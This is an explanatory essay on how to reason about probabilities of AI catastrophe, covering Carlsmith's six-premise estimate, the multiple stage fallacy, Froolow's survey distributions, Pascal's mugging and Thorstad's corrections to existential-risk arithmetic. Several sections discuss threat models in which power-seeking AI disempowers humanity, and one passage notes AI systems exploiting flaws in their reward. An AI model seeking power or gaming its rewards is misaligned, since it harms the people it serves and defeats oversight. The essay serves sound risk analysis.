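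Yudkowsky claims that, over the past few centuries, people who called predictions absurd did worse than if they had said "I don't know". This is doubtful, because his examples are predictions that sounded absurd and came true, and a fair test would also include those that failed. Suppose one forecaster gives every absurd-sounding claim a 1% chance and another gives each 50%. Under the logarithmic score, which depends on the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, the first does worse only if more than about 15% of the claims come true. If the first gives each claim 0.1% instead, the threshold drops to about 10%. Absurd-sounding predictions probably come true less often than that, so absurdity is some evidence against a claim, but it rarely justifies a probability close to zero.

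The apparent absurdity of a forecast is especially weak evidence about AI, because the argument for danger is that the future will not resemble the past. Absurdity is more informative when a forecast violates something more stable than custom, such as physical law. Yudkowsky points out that none of the twentieth century's surprises violated the conservation of energy, as far as anyone knows. A forecast that requires more electricity than the world could generate deserves more suspicion than one that merely sounds like science fiction.

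Alexander partly defends appeals to absurdity. He argues that every argument eventually stops at a premise that people accept because denying it seems absurd. He had mocked Neom, a Saudi building project whose plans include a skyscraper 170 kilometres long, without arguing against it in detail. He could have calculated that the project would cost ten times its budget, but that would have assumed that the Saudis can't build ten times more cheaply than everyone else. He could have checked that assumption against their past projects, but only by assuming that they have no secret construction technology.

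People can't avoid dismissing some claims on intuition, but they can find out how good their intuition is. Alexander suggests recording predictions. If a third of the things someone puts at 1% happen, that person is dismissing claims too early. He also suggests asking why a claim has come up. Nobody needs to investigate whether a random draw between one and a million will be 282,058. Neom, a planned city in Saudi Arabia, deserves more thought because a government is promising to build it, and anyone who dismisses the plan should be able to explain why the government would waste the money. Similarly, anyone who dismisses AI catastrophe should be able to explain why many AI researchers take it seriously. The reason might be hype or groupthink, but such explanations are easy to invent, and Alexander admits that he dislikes this kind of argument.

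### Predictable changes of mind

In his 2023 essay "Predictable updating about AI risk", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes people who become much more worried about AI each time they try a new system. This makes sense if the system is better than they expected. But Carlsmith had expected rapid progress and still felt a jolt when he used that year's systems. He concluded that his gut feeling had not reflected what he already knew.

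His argument starts from a rule of probability. A person's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to have later, weighted by how likely each one is. Carlsmith's example is GPT-6, which was then hypothetical. Someone thinks there is an 80% chance that it will be "scary smart". If it is, they would put the probability of AI catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Their probability today should be:

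0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

But people rarely work out their answer this way. Before the frightening system exists, the same person may imagine it only vaguely and guess a 20% chance of catastrophe if it arrives, which gives 18% overall. If they already know they would say 50% on meeting the system, their estimates are inconsistent, and a bookmaker could exploit this. Suppose they agree today to sell, for $30, a ticket that pays $100 if catastrophe happens, with the sale going ahead only if GPT-6 is scary smart. At 20%, the ticket is worth $20, so the deal looks good. Once the system arrives and their probability rises to 50%, they have to sell for $30 a ticket they now value at $50.

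If people expect to be more worried later, and think the later judgement will be better informed, they should be more worried now. Carlsmith applied this to his own 2021 report, which multiplied the probabilities of six steps to reach a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. He had given the relevant kind of AI a 65% chance of arriving by then, so his figures implied less than an 8% chance of catastrophe if it arrived. When he imagined facing machines that were better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be far more frightened than that figure warranted. Soon after publishing the report, he more than doubled his estimate.

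Carlsmith thinks gut feelings lag behind beliefs because people find it hard to feel anything about abstractions. Everyone knows they will die, but many feel it only when a doctor shows them a scan. He also cites the researcher Katja Grace's comparison to 1935, when the Second World War was abstract only because it hadn't happened yet. If people feel calm because they have never pictured an event in detail, their calm is little evidence that it won't happen.

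#### Which changes are legitimate

A person can reasonably predict which way their mind will change. Someone who is 99% sure that a candidate won an election, and is about to read the result, should expect to become more confident. Their confidence has a 99% chance of rising to 100% and a 1% chance of falling to zero, so the average is still 99%.

People can also reasonably expect to become more worried about something that probably won't happen. Grace suggested the example of a boat passenger who thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead and, if there is one, a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill. The passenger's estimated risk of death is therefore 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. The passenger should expect, with 80% probability, to see no sign and raise the estimate to 10%. Similarly, someone who thinks advanced AI is likely and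 would carry a small risk can expect to become somewhat more worried as it approaches.

But a passenger who sees no sign and jumps to 50% has made a mistake somewhere, since the missing sign justifies a rise of only two percentage points. A predictable change in someone's estimate indicates an error when the average estimate they expect to hold later differs from the one they hold today, or when their estimate moves a long way although everything has gone as they expected.

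The rule also limits how much someone can expect a low estimate to grow. They can assign at most a 1 in x chance to their estimate ever becoming x times as large. If someone at 1% thought there was a 20% chance of later reaching 10%, those futures alone would contribute 2% to their average future estimate, which has to equal 1%. Someone at one in five million, a figure that Carlsmith takes from the philosopher David Thorstad, can allow at most a one in ten thousand chance of ever reaching 0.2%. Likewise, a pessimist at 99.99% can allow at most a 1% chance of ever falling to 99%.

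#### What the rule leaves open

The mathematics shows that the person in the GPT-6 example is inconsistent, but not which number to change. They could raise the 18%, or decide that the 50% would be the result of panic. People with a fear of flying know that a crash will seem more likely once they are on the plane, but they shouldn't raise their estimate in advance. Carlsmith generally trusts his future self more, because that self will have seen more. Likewise, if he later meets advanced AI and finds it less frightening than he expected, he will take that as evidence that he worries too much now. This trust is a judgement about whose view is better, and readers can reasonably disagree with it.

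He warns against taking the rule too literally. People don't have a complete set of probabilities for every future, and an earlier estimate may have been wrong. Someone who once said 0.1% and now finds the evidence convincing should change the figure, even if the jump makes their earlier self look foolish.

*Alignment, Goals, and The Gut-Head Gap*, an essay that mainly reviews a research paper on AI risk, also takes up Carlsmith's argument and suggests that the main error is a failure of imagination, which then leads people to misjudge the probability. The essay recommends concrete stories about how AI could lead to disaster, so that people can feel what an abstract argument implies. This may well make gut feelings more responsive, but each added detail makes a story less likely to be true as a whole, while often making it more convincing. People would also need vivid stories about AI going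 well, or the exercise would only train them to be afraid.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Others accept that both their models and their intuitions are unreliable, and conclude that there is little to worry about. Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* criticizes this inference that because nobody has any idea what will happen, it will be fine. He was replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels, that extinction by AI was one distant possibility among many, and that people should go ahead with AI.

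Alexander imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship 100 miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would be reassured by not knowing what to expect. He then considers several ways of turning uncertainty into a low probability. One uses a base rate, since none of perhaps a hundred major inventions has wiped out humanity. But one could instead count the dozen or so times that a more intelligent human species appeared, after which, he says, its predecessor died out. Choosing between these comparisons requires an argument beyond the uncertainty itself.

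If someone instead lists a hundred possible outcomes and gives extinction one chance in a hundred, the estimate depends on how finely they divide the harmless outcomes, such as the aliens being traders, missionaries or scientists. Treating a lack of proof of danger as proof of safety is also a mistake. Alexander recalls that early in the Covid pandemic, doctors took the absence of studies on human-to-human spread to mean that the virus did not spread between people.

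The fallacy can be explained with a formula from Ord and colleagues, which adds the risk if an argument is sound to the risk if it is flawed, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a model puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and a reader thinks the model has an even chance of being sound. The reader's total risk must then be at least 10%, and it is exactly 10% only if the reader assumes there is no risk when the model is wrong. People who commit the fallacy often ignore the 10% too, treating their doubts about the model as if they had refuted it.

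Rejecting a model also means relying on another one, usually unstated. A reader who dismisses the toy model of AI arrival and keeps planning for thirty years of ordinary life is assuming, for instance, that effective compute will grow by a factor of only 1.58 a year. Nobody has checked that forecast because it hasn't been written down. Alexander says that any low number needs its own argument, and so does a high one.

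Alexander proposes 50% for complete ignorance, but this has the same problem he found in counting outcomes. "AI kills everyone", "AI makes everyone rich" and "AI changes little" can't each have a 50% chance. Ignorance alone doesn't justify a high or a low probability. Alexander reached his own estimate of 33% for extinction by AI by thinking about AI.

*Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset* discusses a related defence of explicit estimates, which is that people have to act anyway and will rely on vague estimates if they don't write down explicit ones. The essay replies that writing them down helps only when people already have a roughly correct picture of what could happen. Someone who sits down at a poker table without knowing what a card game is should ask about the rules before estimating odds. If AI forecasters are in that position, precise probabilities could distract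 them from learning how the world works. This is a good reason to spend more time on the structure of a model, but it doesn't help anyone who has to decide now, because they will still rely on some picture of the future even if they don't state it.

### Replies in defence of intuition

The nurses had real evidence that they couldn't describe. If a hospital had ignored them until they could give reasons, babies would have died. Similarly, an AI researcher may have seen hundreds of projects stall for reasons that are hard to list, and may therefore feel that a forecast is too fast. When pressed for reasons, such people may offer the first plausible argument that comes to mind, then abandon their hunch when someone refutes that argument, even though the hunch never depended on it. It is more useful to ask what experience the hunch comes from and how often similar hunches have been right.

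Written arguments also leave things out. *Alignment, Goals, and The Gut-Head Gap* reviews a paper by Richard Ngo and colleagues on how trained AI systems could come to threaten humanity. The essay accepts several of the paper's steps, including that AI systems exploit flaws in how people reward them, but finds much less support for the step from ordinary goals, such as running a company profitably, to goals broad enough to threaten civilisation. Someone who felt vaguely unconvinced by the paper might have been responding to that gap.

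Cowen makes a similar point about arguments for catastrophe in general. It is easy to describe how things could be destroyed, but survival depends on many small adjustments that nobody can list in advance. He thinks people become more pessimistic the longer they argue about the future from first principles. If he is right, explicit reasoning about AI tends to predict disaster even when every step looks sound. However, his observation doesn't show how strong this tendency is, and modellers can partly correct for it by looking just as hard for ways things could go well.

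Clever arguments for false conclusions are also easy to make. Suppose that only one in twenty of the startling conclusions a reader encounters is true, and the reader finds a flaw in 70% of the arguments for the false ones and none of those for the true ones. Failing to find a flaw then raises the probability that a conclusion is true from 5% to only about 15%. The reader is right to remain doubtful, even without an answer to the argument. But if the conclusion is that AI will probably cause a catastrophe, a 15% chance that it is true is far too high to ignore.

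Gut feelings may also depend more on the people around us than on the facts. Alexander worries that readers who already thought Neom was silly would take his mockery as further evidence, although he had hardly investigated it. AI catastrophe can come to feel almost certain among people who discuss it every day, while it feels ridiculous among people who never mention it. This weakens Carlsmith's case for trusting the later, more worried self. If someone expects to become more worried mainly because their friends will, the expected rise in worry is more like the nervous flyer's than the boat passenger's, and they shouldn't adopt it in advance. The same doubt applies to people whose calm comes from their colleagues.

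An objection becomes much more useful when it names a missing factor. If a reader of the toy model says that money and chips will run short after three years, the modeller can add that limit and see how far the date moves. Others can check the objection against data on spending and chip production. Klein's premortem can help people find such factors. A team imagines that its plan has already failed, and each member spends two minutes writing down why. Forecasters could do the same by imagining first that the predicted date has passed and nothing has happened, and then that the event came ten years early.

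Someone who still can't name anything may be like the nurses, or may only be uncomfortable with a strange idea. We can't tell which from the feeling alone, but the person's track record can help. An unexplained doubt about next year's AI systems deserves real weight if it comes from someone who has often been right about such things. No one has a track record on whether AI will cause a catastrophe, so we can't judge an unexplained feeling of dread or calm about it in this way.

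## Estimates of catastrophe built by multiplying steps

Carlsmith published every number behind his 5% estimate, so readers who find it far too low or far too high can look for the step where they disagree.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance that people lose control of power-seeking AI by 2070 and that this causes an existential catastrophe, an event that drastically reduces the value of humanity's long-term future. He considered systems that make plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. He divided his argument into premises and gave each one a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

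| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
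| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He gives specific reasons to doubt each premise. Incentives might be weak, for instance, if collections of narrow tools can handle most tasks. Developers might find it fairly easy to train away the worst behaviour, or might notice it in testing. A trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would still be very far from humanity losing control of its future.

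Carlsmith called the numbers unstable. Low and high guesses for each premise gave overall probabilities from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also thought the true figure was a percentage point or two higher, because AI could cause a catastrophe in ways that don't fit all six premises.

In May 2022 he raised his estimate to above 10%, in a note that gave no reasons and no new figures for the premises. One possible reason is the fear he expected to feel when such systems arrived. Another, which people can assess without sharing that fear, appears in his reply to a critic. He was considering a higher probability that a trillion-dollar disaster would grow into a complete loss of control, because the two seemed more closely linked than he had assumed. Raising that probability from 40% to 80% would by itself bring the total to just over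 10%.

### The multiple stage fallacy

Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), criticized Carlsmith's estimate in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He put the risk at 77% or more and suspected that Carlsmith's figure was low mostly because of how the argument was structured. Yudkowsky had named this problem the multiple stage fallacy. People can make almost any event look unlikely by splitting it into many steps and multiplying the probabilities.

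Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* describes the standard example, a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and concluded that his overall chance was about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied that Trump had a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

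The multiplication itself is correct, so any error must be in the numbers or the list of steps. One common error is to avoid probabilities close to 100%, which can feel overconfident. The effect grows quickly with the number of steps:

| Probability of each step | 3 steps | 6 steps | 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| 80% | 51% | 26% | 7% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 28% |
| 95% | 86% | 74% | 54% |

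Someone who thinks a six-step event has a 50% chance of happening must assign each step a probability of about 89% on average. Lowering each step to 80% out of modesty reduces the estimate for the whole event to 26%.

People also forget, when estimating the chance of each step, to assume that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose controlling AI is equally likely to be hard or easy. Each of three steps towards disaster has a 90% chance if it is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Averaged over the two cases, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying these gives 12.5%. But if the first step happens, control is probably hard, so the second step has an 82% chance. If both happen, the third has an 89% chance. Multiplying 50%, 82% and 89% gives the correct answer of 36.5%, almost three times as high. Silver probably made this mistake. He seems to have pictured Trump entering the final stages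 as the candidate he was in August 2015, but a Trump who had already won the early stages would have been much stronger.

In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) examines a model by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne in which disaster happens only if several layers of protection all fail. He argues that even someone with no idea how well each layer works should consider disaster more likely than it first appears, because the layers are linked.

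The third error is leaving out other routes to the same outcome. Trump won enough delegates to skip the contested convention that Silver had listed as the sixth stage. Carlsmith acknowledged that people might deploy dangerous systems by accident, or build them out of curiosity without strong incentives, but he doubted that such routes made up most of the risk.

Soares's charge is hard to prove against Carlsmith. Carlsmith also wrote a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which also gives about 5%. If the extra steps had lowered his estimate, the shorter version should have given a higher figure. But this is weak evidence, since he was used to thinking in six steps and had tried to make his versions consistent. Soares's own estimate did fall with more steps, from 77% with three to 69% with six, and he took the gap as a sign that he hadn't fully corrected for the fallacy.

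### Why people still multiply

Yudkowsky advises against ever using the method. The alternative is to guess the total directly, but that guess still implies judgements about the steps. Someone who puts the risk at 30% and accepts Carlsmith's 65% for the first premise is committed to 46% for the other five premises together. If they also accept his 80% for incentives, they are committed to 58% for the remaining four, a figure they may never have considered.

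A series of plausible steps can also make a conclusion seem too likely. A reader who finds each of six steps 80% likely may come away convinced, although the chance that all six are true is only 26%. In a related mistake, the conjunction fallacy, people judge a detailed story more likely than one of its parts. Carlsmith had some of this worry about his own argument, which struck him as "a very specific way things could go". He suspected that such visions of the future are usually wrong.

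Carlsmith replied to Soares that some claims do require many things to happen. For example, it is right to multiply probabilities when estimating the chance that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. A good breakdown divides the argument where the real uncertainties are and makes any cause shared by several steps a separate step.

As a different check, Soares suggested writing a chain for survival as well. Suppose humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. With illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%, which leaves a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. Carlsmith objected that humanity might survive even if some of these were missing, so this chain also leaves out routes to its outcome. If humanity survived in a quarter of the cases where something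 was missing, its chances would rise to 42%. The results of the two chains probably won't add up to 100%, and the gap shows how much the form of the argument affects the answer.

The same dispute returned after Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and estimated the risk in five steps. He gave a 90% chance that people build superintelligent agents, 30% that ordinary training fails to make them safe, 30% that better methods also fail, 40% that people don't shut the systems down after near misses, and 80% that the systems can then defeat humanity. The product is 2.6%. He considered himself an optimist but still called it insane to run a risk that high.

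Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that the blogger had committed the multiple stage fallacy despite knowing about it. He named several routes to catastrophe that the estimate left out. One dangerous system might be enough even if most were safe, and people might gradually lose power without any AI attacking them. Harms also showed that multiplying steps can produce a high estimate of risk. If humanity has to survive superintelligence every year for a century, and someone puts the chance of survival at 99% each year, the chance of disaster over the century is 63%.

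The blogger anticipated this objection and said he had estimated each step assuming that the earlier safeguards had failed. That is the right procedure, but his figures for the two training steps look doubtful. He gave ordinary training a 70% chance of success, and gave better methods the same 70% if ordinary training failed. But that failure would be evidence that the problem is hard. If it lowered the second figure to 40%, the total would double to 5.2%.

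### Froolow's distributions

Carlsmith and his critics mostly used a single number for each step. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay that the health economist Bates posted in 2022 under the name Froolow, instead used the whole range of answers from a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk. Bates based the questions on Carlsmith's premises and asked about catastrophe from out-of-control AI at any date, assuming that advanced AI is invented. When he averaged the answers to each question and multiplied the averages, he got 18.7%.

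He then picked one person's answer to each question at random, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%. This happened, he says, because high answers can't make up for a low one. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and even a sixth answer of 100% doesn't raise the product. His headline figure for the risk was 1.6%.

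Bates borrowed the method from Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, who had used it to explain why we see no aliens. If a coin toss decides whether the universe contains ten billion other civilisations or none, the average is five billion, but there is a 50% chance that there are none. The average is therefore misleading when the question is whether any exist.

Critics on the forum where Bates posted the essay replied that this reasoning doesn't carry over to AI, because the chance of catastrophe is already a probability. If a coin toss decides whether we live in a world with a 3% risk or one with a 33% risk, our risk is 18%, the ordinary average. He had instead used the geometric mean of the odds, which means converting each probability to odds, multiplying the odds together, taking the nth root for n estimates, and converting the result back to a probability. For 3% and 33%, this gives about 11%.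 In his simulation, about one run in twenty had a risk of 50% or more. If the runs represent possible worlds, those runs alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the average risk, which is already more than 1.6%.

The ordinary average of his 5,000 products was 9.65%. Using the same survey, one can therefore report very different risks:

| How the answers are combined | Risk |
|---|---|
| Ask people for the total directly, then average | 23.2% |
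| Average each step, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Mix answers at random, multiply, take the ordinary average | 9.65% |
| Mix answers at random, multiply, take the geometric mean of the odds | 1.6% |

Bates used the geometric mean of the odds to get both 18.7% and 1.6%. The results differ so much because this average gives great weight to answers near 0% or 100%. If two people answer 50% and 99.9%, the ordinary average is 75%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives 97%. Averaging the steps first lets very confident answers pull several steps up towards 100%. When the products are averaged instead, very small products pull the total down. When Bates removed extreme answers at a commenter's suggestion, the 1.6% rose to about 7%.

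Bates had reason to use the geometric mean of the odds, which is a common default for combining forecasts from equally well-informed people. But each simulated product mixed answers from different people, so it wasn't any one person's forecast. Mixing answers also assumes that the steps are independent, and he conceded that the method is very brittle when they aren't. If they are independent, uncertainty about each step doesn't lower the expected risk, because the ordinary average of the products equals the product of the averages. If the steps' probabilities tend to be high or low together, as in the example of hard and easy worlds, the expected risk goes up.

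Bates cared more about the spread of possible risks than about the 1.6% estimate. Someone whose house has a 10% yearly risk of fire might just buy insurance. If the true risk is either 1% or 50%, depending on which electrician did the wiring, the owner should find out who it was. This is a good reason to look at distributions, but critics doubted that his survey measured that kind of uncertainty, because it recorded how far people disagreed, and people can disagree widely even when they are all estimating the same risk.

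Bates later multiplied each survey respondent's answers for the individual steps and averaged the products using the geometric mean of the odds, which gave about 2.3%. Averaging their direct estimates of the total the same way gave 23.2%, about ten times as much. The comparison is rough because some answers were missing, but many respondents seem to have had an intuition about the total that their answers for the steps didn't support.

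A single probability can also hide how much an expert knows. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes splitting an expert's view into evidence for catastrophe, evidence against it and ignorance, with the three shares adding up to one. Two experts who both say 25% might have different shares, such as 0.25, 0.75 and 0 for the first and 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996 for the second. The ratio of evidence for and against is the same, but the second expert knows almost nothing and would probably change the estimate a lot after one good experiment. A policymaker who heard only the 0.001 might feel reassured, although the second expert has hardly any evidence of safety either.

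### What an objection to the total can do

As with the toy model of AI arrival, a feeling that the total is too low or too high is only a reason to look for a fault. In Carlsmith's chain, the fault could be a wrong probability for one step, an overlooked dependence between steps, or a route to catastrophe that the chain leaves out.

In 2023 superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests, assessed the six premises as part of a project funded by Carlsmith's employer. Soares had also given quick figures for the premises, using a somewhat broader idea of dangerous AI.

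| Premise | Superforecasters | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems possible | 80% | 65% | 85% |
| Strong incentives | 90% | 80% | 100% |
| Safety much harder | 58% | 40% | 90% |
| Trillion-dollar damage | 25% | 65% | 95% |
| Humanity loses power | 5% | 40% | 95% |
| Existential catastrophe | 40% | 95% | 100% |
| Product | 0.2% | 5% | 69% |

The superforecasters' direct estimate for the whole chain was 1%, five times the product of their estimates for the individual steps. Part of that gap may arise because the product of group medians needn't equal the median of each person's product. Still, direct estimates were higher than the products for the superforecasters, in Bates's survey and in Soares's replies, as the fallacy predicts. We can't tell from this whether the direct estimates were more accurate.

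The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, so a general feeling that AI risk is exaggerated can't explain their low total. The widest disagreement is over whether a trillion-dollar AI disaster would grow until humanity lost power. Replacing Carlsmith's estimate for that premise with the superforecasters' 5% cuts his total to 0.6%, while using Soares's 95% raises it to 12%.

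Soares thinks that an AI able to cause a trillion dollars of damage would probably also be able to disempower humanity, and that society would waste any warning it got. He points to Covid, which cost trillions of dollars and, he predicted, would not lead governments to stop risky research on viruses. Carlsmith finds the example fairly compelling, but points to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, much smaller disasters that led to strong reactions against nuclear power. People who disagree about the 5% can compare cases like these and ask how much more capable an AI would have to be to disempower humanity than to cause a trillion dollars of damage.

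## Expected-value and cost-effectiveness results that seem too extreme

In some calculations of what preventing an AI catastrophe is worth, it hardly matters whether the chance of catastrophe is 1% or 5%, although that difference would matter a lot to most decisions. If enough lives are at stake, even a one in a hundred million chance of saving them has a higher expected value than almost anything else a donor could do.

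The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the best-known calculation of this kind in 2013. He supposed that a billion people live on Earth at any one time for another billion years. If each lives for a hundred years, that makes 10 quadrillion future lives (a 1 followed by 16 zeros). Lowering the probability of extinction by one in a hundred million then saves, in expectation:

10,000,000,000,000,000 × 1/100,000,000 = 100,000,000 lives

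Bostrom considered his estimate of future lives conservative because it left out space settlement and digital minds. If a reduction in existential risk cost a billion dollars and saved 100 million lives in expectation, each life would cost $10, while the best global health charities need several thousand dollars to save one.

Carl Shulman, commenting on GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, argued that anyone who dismisses such a result because they are certain no project is ever that effective must also conclude that humanity has almost no chance of a long future. If humanity does have a fair chance of one, then some past projects, such as tracking dangerous asteroids, were enormously effective. Shulman doubted that intuitions about charity could justify that conclusion about humanity's future.

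### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky coined the name "Pascal's mugging" for a thought experiment in which this kind of reasoning goes badly wrong. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turns it into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with ten times its contents. Pascal refuses, and a larger promise doesn't persuade him because he doubts that the mugger has that much money.

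The mugger then says that he has magic powers. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has them and would keep any promise, however generous. The wallet is worth about one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal's expected gain is 100 happy days, compared with the one he would give up. He can't find a flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

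Pascal could refuse the mugger at first because he found larger promised rewards less believable. That protected him only while his probability fell at least as fast as the reward grew, and the mugger named the reward after hearing the probability.

Pascal could also allow for his own errors, as shrinkage does. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, works through a case with two equally common types of mugger. One type has a one in 10 quadrillion chance of being honest, the other is 10,000 times less likely to be honest, and Pascal can't tell them apart. When he judges a mugger to be the more honest type, the offer is worth about half of what he calculates, so he should turn down an offer that seems worth 1.5 wallets but still accept one that seems worth 100. When he judges a mugger to be the less honest type, he should raise his estimate about 5,000 times, which makes him more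 willing to deal with the muggers who seem less honest. The correction changes how large a reward must be for Pascal to accept, but he should always accept if the reward is large enough.

Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* replaces the mugger's magic with Bostrom's 10 quadrillion lives. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal's descendant that a plague is about to kill everyone, and that buying the stranger a £2 pint will keep a vaccine factory open. The descendant gives the plague a one in a billion chance and the rest of the story one in a million. Multiplying these probabilities by 10 quadrillion lives gives an expected ten lives saved for £2. This is Bostrom's calculation with a much smaller probability.

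### Reckless, timid or inconsistent

Abandoning expected value would not be enough to escape the problem. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with a probability of 99.9%, then 100 years at 99.8%, and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and reduces the chance of getting them to 99.9% of what it was. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is for a number of years with 50,000 zeros, but the chance that it works is less than one in a billion trillion, and the person dies that night.

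Each trade looks good, but making all of them looks terrible. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every rule for ranking such gambles has one of three faults. A reckless rule ranks an arbitrarily small chance of something good enough above any sure thing, however good. A timid rule sometimes ranks passing up an arbitrarily large gain above accepting a tiny drop in the probability of winning. A non-transitive rule can rank each ticket above the one before without ranking the last above the first, so someone who followed it might pay the devil for every trade and then pay again to get the first ticket back.

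Maximizing expected value leads to reckless choices if there is no limit to how valuable an outcome can be, and timid ones if there is a limit. Suppose the value of extra life approaches a ceiling and is halfway there at 1,000 years. A person who maximizes expected value accepts six trades that leave them with a 99.4% chance of living a million years. They then refuse to exchange that for a 99.3% chance of any longer life, even a trillion trillion years, because the value of a million years is already so close to the ceiling that extra years can't make up for the lower probability.

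Many people could accept a limit on how much value extra years can add to their own lives. A similar limit for suffering is harder to accept, since another year of misery doesn't seem to matter less because there have already been many. Timidity can also make the best choice depend on events in remote places and times that nobody can influence. Recklessness is hard to accept too, because it means preferring even the tiniest chance of an infinite reward to any guaranteed finite one.

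Another possible rule is to ignore very small probabilities, such as those below one in a million. A driver who followed it might never fasten a seatbelt, since the chance of a fatal crash on any single short trip is probably lower than that. In *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, Kokotajlo (2018) argues that most rules that would undermine the case for the usual projects to protect the long-term future would also undermine the case for wearing seatbelts, voting and building safer nuclear reactors. But he thinks it naive to prioritize preventing extinction even if the chance of success is one in a quadrillion.

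We can't learn from any future event which fault to accept. Suppose two people agree on every probability in the devil's offer, and one takes the last ticket while the other keeps the first. The one with the last ticket dies that night, as both expected, so neither has a reason to change their mind. They can only compare the choices each rule would require in other cases and decide which they find hardest to accept.

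Pascal can therefore reasonably refuse the mugger without finding an error in the mugger's arithmetic. The sense that he should keep his wallet is a judgement about values, and the expected-value formula is only a proposal for how to make such judgements. But people who refuse for this reason can't rely on unlimited expected value when it supports a cause they like.

### Later catastrophes and smaller populations

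Bostrom's figure of 10 quadrillion lives is also a claim about the future, so people can dispute it on factual grounds. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, grants that future lives count and that larger expected totals are better, but he thinks Bostrom and others greatly overstate the value of reducing existential risk.

Thorstad's first correction is to distinguish risk in one century from risk over the whole future. To reach 10 quadrillion lives, humanity has to survive ten million centuries. If the risk of extinction in each century is r, the chance of surviving N centuries is (1 − r)^N. For this chance to be even one in a hundred million, r must be below about two in a million. Thorstad cites estimates of 15 to 20% for this century, which is roughly 100,000 times as high. Bostrom's seemingly tiny improvement may therefore require an enormous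 fall in risk that lasts for millions of centuries, which people alive today have little control over.

His second correction accounts for later catastrophes. Suppose the risk is 20% in every century. People who survive this century have an 80% chance of surviving the next one, a 64% chance of surviving the next two, and so on. The expected number of further centuries is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + ..., which adds up to 4. At a billion lives per century, that is 4 billion future lives instead of 10 quadrillion.

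| Later risk per century | Expected further centuries | Expected future lives | Lives saved by cutting this century's risk by one in a hundred million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 million | 10 quadrillion | 100 million |
| 0.1% | 999 | 1 trillion | 10,000 |
| 1% | 99 | 99 billion | 990 |
| 20% | 4 | 4 billion | 40 |

Thorstad applies both corrections to a published estimate for preventing biological catastrophes. The programme costs $250 billion and lowers biological risk by 1% of its current level. In the most favourable case, the original estimate was about 13 cents per year of life saved. If the total risk of extinction is 20% per century, the cost rises to $50. If the programme also lowers biological risk only in this century, the cost is $250. Thorstad's benchmark for global health charities is about $100, so with both corrections the programme is less cost-effective than those charities.

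It follows, as he argues in *High risk, low reward*, that the more dangers humanity faces, the less valuable it is to prevent one of them, because the others shorten the future that prevention would save. This is surprising because people often cite those many dangers as a reason that prevention is urgent. Suppose biological risk is 0.5% per century. The programme then costs $1,000 per year of life if the total risk is 20%, but $50 if the total is 1%.

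The third correction is to Bostrom's assumption that the population would stay at a billion. Fertility is already too low in most rich countries to keep numbers stable, and Thorstad cites a projection in which, if current trends continue, only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. With 25 billion future lives, Bostrom's reduction would save 250 people even if no other catastrophe ever happened. As Thorstad acknowledges, nobody can forecast birth rates over thousands of years with much confidence, but that uncertainty also applies to Bostrom's assumption of a constant population.

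Despite the title of his paper, these corrections concern the calculation's factual assumptions and structure, not morality, so someone could accept all three and still value future people as much as Bostrom does.

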